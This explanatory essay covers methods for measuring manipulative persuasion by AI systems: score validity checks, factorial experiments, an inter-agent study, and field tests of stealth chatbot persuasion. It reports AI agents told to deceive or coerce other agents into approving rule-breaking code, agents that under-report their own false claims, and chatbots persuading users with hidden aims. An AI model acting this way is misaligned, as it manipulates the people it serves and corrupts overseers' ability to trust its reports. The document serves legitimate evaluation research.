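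### Checking that the scores are distinct

Seven rows are useful only if they measure different things. An AI judge that rates a transcript as bad overall might score it high for pressure, concealment and lying alike. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this kind of problem called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several properties ("traits") by several methods and correlate all the scores. Different methods' scores for the same property should correlate, and more strongly than one method's scores for different properties.

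For the bank's adviser, the two methods could be an AI judge that reads the transcripts and a questionnaire for the savers. The conversations should come from advisers told only to sell the fund, because in the eight experimental groups the researchers made the properties vary independently, which would keep the correlations artificially low. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| Average correlation between | Distinct properties | A judge's general impression | One property under three names |
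|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the same property by different methods | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Scores for different properties by the same method | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Scores for different properties by different methods | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

In the middle column, the scores are similar mainly because they come from the same judge, so the researchers need a better judge. The last column shows a worse problem for the whole approach: the judge's score for pressure predicts the savers' ratings of deception almost as well as it predicts their ratings of pressure, so the scores aren't measuring separate properties.

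*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applies a similar check to personality tests and requires the correlation for the same trait to exceed the correlations for different traits by more than 0.40 on average. The gaps between the first and last rows of the table are 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05, so only the first column passes. The cutoff is a convention, and a test that narrowly missed it might still be useful.

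AI tests often fail checks of this kind. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 56 tests ranked 53 models. Tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. One well-known bias test produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Tests with the same format sometimes agreed more than tests of the same concept. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove a test invalid, because two tests may reasonably define a concept differently. For instance, a judge might rate how forceful the wording is, while a saver rates how hard it felt to say no.

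Varying the judge and the conversations separately helps show whether an adviser's high score for pressure depends on which judge reads the transcripts. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) does this kind of comparison for five tests of harmful behaviour, scoring every test's prompts with every test's scoring method. A persuasion test could likewise run several judges over several sets of conversations.

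The three properties can be correlated and still be worth measuring separately. Taller people tend to be heavier, yet a doctor who knew only a patient's height couldn't tell whether the patient had lost weight. Some sceptics would still expect the check to fail because the properties tend to occur together. Pressure makes persuasion easier to notice, as the strong negative correlation between coerciveness and covertness in Muir and colleagues' ratings suggests, and persuaders who hide an aim often end up lying about it. The experimental groups test whether one property can change while the others stay the same. If researchers can't find any way to raise pressure without also raising detection, they should report intensity and covertness as one scale.

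### Tests that already vary several things

Akbulut and colleagues already report a model's conduct and its effect separately. Zaman and colleagues go further with a full factorial design, crossing five kinds of instruction with three levels of reward and three of difficulty, for 45 combinations in each of six settings. These factors are circumstances that might lead a model to manipulate, whereas intensity, covertness and deceptiveness describe what it then does. Their equation also has no interaction terms, so they can't tell from it whether permission to manipulate matters more when honesty is unlikely to succeed.

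Their results also show why one setting isn't enough, since difficulty affected the scores most in some settings, and instructions or rewards did in others. This split looked clear across the 36 combinations of model and setting, but it could have been chance once the analysis allowed for there being only six settings (p = 0.106). Testing thousands of savers as they choose a fund would likewise reveal little about how people choose medicines or candidates.

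*Inter-Agent Influence*, from November 2026, compares different kinds of influence directly, though the targets are AI agents. In its three main settings, one agent asks another to approve something that breaks written rules, such as code with a known security flaw. The researchers told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the second. In the coercion runs, they also gave it tools to carry out threats. They compared approval rates with a baseline in which the first agent had no such instruction.

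| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise in approvals, only attempts that followed the instructions | Transcripts with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 17.7 points | 57% |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points | At least 77% |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 15.0 points | 42% |

Only 3.5% of baseline transcripts contained a false claim. The instruction to persuade forbade making things up, but more than half of the persuasion transcripts contained a false claim. The persuasion and deception runs therefore differed much less in truthfulness than you would expect from their names.

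Threats were equally hard to isolate. Of the 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7% came either at the target's first reply or after the first agent had also argued its case. The target never gave a threat as its reason for approving, but when it rejected a request after a threat, it named the coercion 80% of the time. The agents seemed fairly good at recognising open pressure and much worse at recognising lies. They may also have given in to some threats without admitting it.

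The experiment can't estimate interactions, because no group was told to combine two kinds of influence, and no group varied covertness on its own. Also, a rejected agent could keep trying in the influence runs but not in the baseline, so part of each rise may come from the extra attempts.

Anyone who varies properties through instructions will have the same difficulty, because models follow instructions loosely. Discarding the transcripts in which the model broke the rules barely changed the result for persuasion in this case, but it leaves a sample that isn't random. If an agent lies mainly when its target resists, discarding the lies also discards the most stubborn targets. It is safer to keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, publish the levels actually achieved, and leave the model less room to improvise. *Inter-Agent Influence* also recommends designs that constrain what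 the influencing agent can do. Fixed fact sheets and length limits would partly constrain the bank's adviser.

An agent's confessions are a poor way to verify deception. After each run, the researchers asked the first agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false. The share of false claims that agents acknowledged ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test that counted only admitted lies would make models that admit less look more honest.

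### Combinations that researchers can't or shouldn't run

Some of the eight groups may not get the combination of properties they were meant to test. If savers in the forceful, hidden groups guess the adviser's aim as often as savers who have read the disclosure, the aim wasn't hidden from them, though the researchers might still be able to hide the fee. The researchers should then report that forceful persuasion with a hidden aim didn't occur, which is useful to a regulator worried about that combination.

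Ethics committees will worry most about the forceful, hidden, false group, which resembles an investment scam. *The Hidden Puppet Master* suggests what they may accept. It kept to everyday questions, excluded extreme or illegal harms, obtained consent, and told all participants at the end what the chatbot's hidden incentive had been. A fund experiment could use imaginary money and correct the false figures immediately afterwards. Costello and colleagues found that such corrections more than undid the effect of arguments for conspiracy theories.

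If the committee still refuses, the researchers can leave out that group and estimate its result from the other seven. This requires assuming that there is no interaction among all three properties. With the invented results, the estimate is

13 + 8 + 12 − 5 − 9 − 10 + 7 = 16

which matches the missing figure exactly, because the invented numbers contain no such interaction. Real ones might.

Leaving out more groups is risky. Four groups are enough to estimate three main effects, and a team could choose four that leave out the scam: mild, open and true; forceful, hidden and true; forceful, open and false; and mild, hidden and false. In the invented data, the two truthful groups average (7 + 13) / 2 = 10, and the two false ones average (8 + 12) / 2 = 10. False figures add 3 points in every comparison between otherwise identical advisers, but here they would appear to have no effect because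 the interaction between force and hiding cancels it out.

Researchers could also use simulated savers for the worst combinations. *CogManip* used a language model as the user in all its large-scale tests so that no person had to face emotional coercion. Simulations can't replace the missing people, but researchers can first check whether simulated savers reproduce the results of the seven groups run with real people. If they don't, there is little reason to trust their results for the eighth.

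### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Even a well-run test of this kind would measure persuasion among people who had agreed to talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

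Eight weeks of stealth moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with stealth and 21 points with the conversation.

This tenfold gap doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the aim, because other things differed too. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

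In the published figures, assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations. The overall effect was therefore 0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035. If the same people had moved as much as those in the open conversation (0.36 standard deviations), it would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18. By this rough estimate, limited reach halved the effect, and weaker influence on the people reached cut it by a further factor of about five.

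To measure how much of that factor comes from covertness, the experiment would need two more groups: one that has a full conversation about basic income with a hidden persuader, and one that gets brief mentions from an assistant that has disclosed its aim. A side experiment in the same study comes close to the first. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions to be positive about it with some people and balanced with others. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.168 standard deviations afterwards and by 0.101 three weeks later. The comparison is loose because the topic was different, but a hidden aim evidently doesn't prevent persuasion in a full conversation.

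Stealth also had a commercial drawback, because users in that group were slightly less willing to go on using the assistant and slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for the open conversation). Velez and colleagues argue that a company that wanted larger effects would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and that users would notice either more easily.

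In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have already agreed to pay attention. During the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of voters texted by one campaign's chatbots replied. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence because many factors affect election results and advertisements aren't conversations.

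Lab experiments can also underestimate how persuasive AI is. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares two results for GPT-4o on arguments from ChangeMyView. OpenAI's paid raters placed its replies at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the secret accounts run by the Zurich researchers reached about the 98th percentile of real users. The first figure is based on raters' grades and the second on changes of mind. The secret accounts could also pose as trauma counsellors, which an ethical experiment wouldn't allow. Linch still thinks AI is less persuasive in the world than in experiments, and puts its overall ability somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's.

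The effect on a population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each person reached. The factorial test, run in a laboratory, measures only the second. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring reach as well, which would add an eighth row to the table of results for the two advisers. Reach depends heavily on the subject. On their platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, while everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5%.

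Savers come to the bank's adviser to talk about money, so it wouldn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject. Laboratory results may therefore carry over better to financial advice and shopping than to politics. However, a saver with £20,000 of her own at stake will probably read the terms more carefully than a participant with an imaginary sum.
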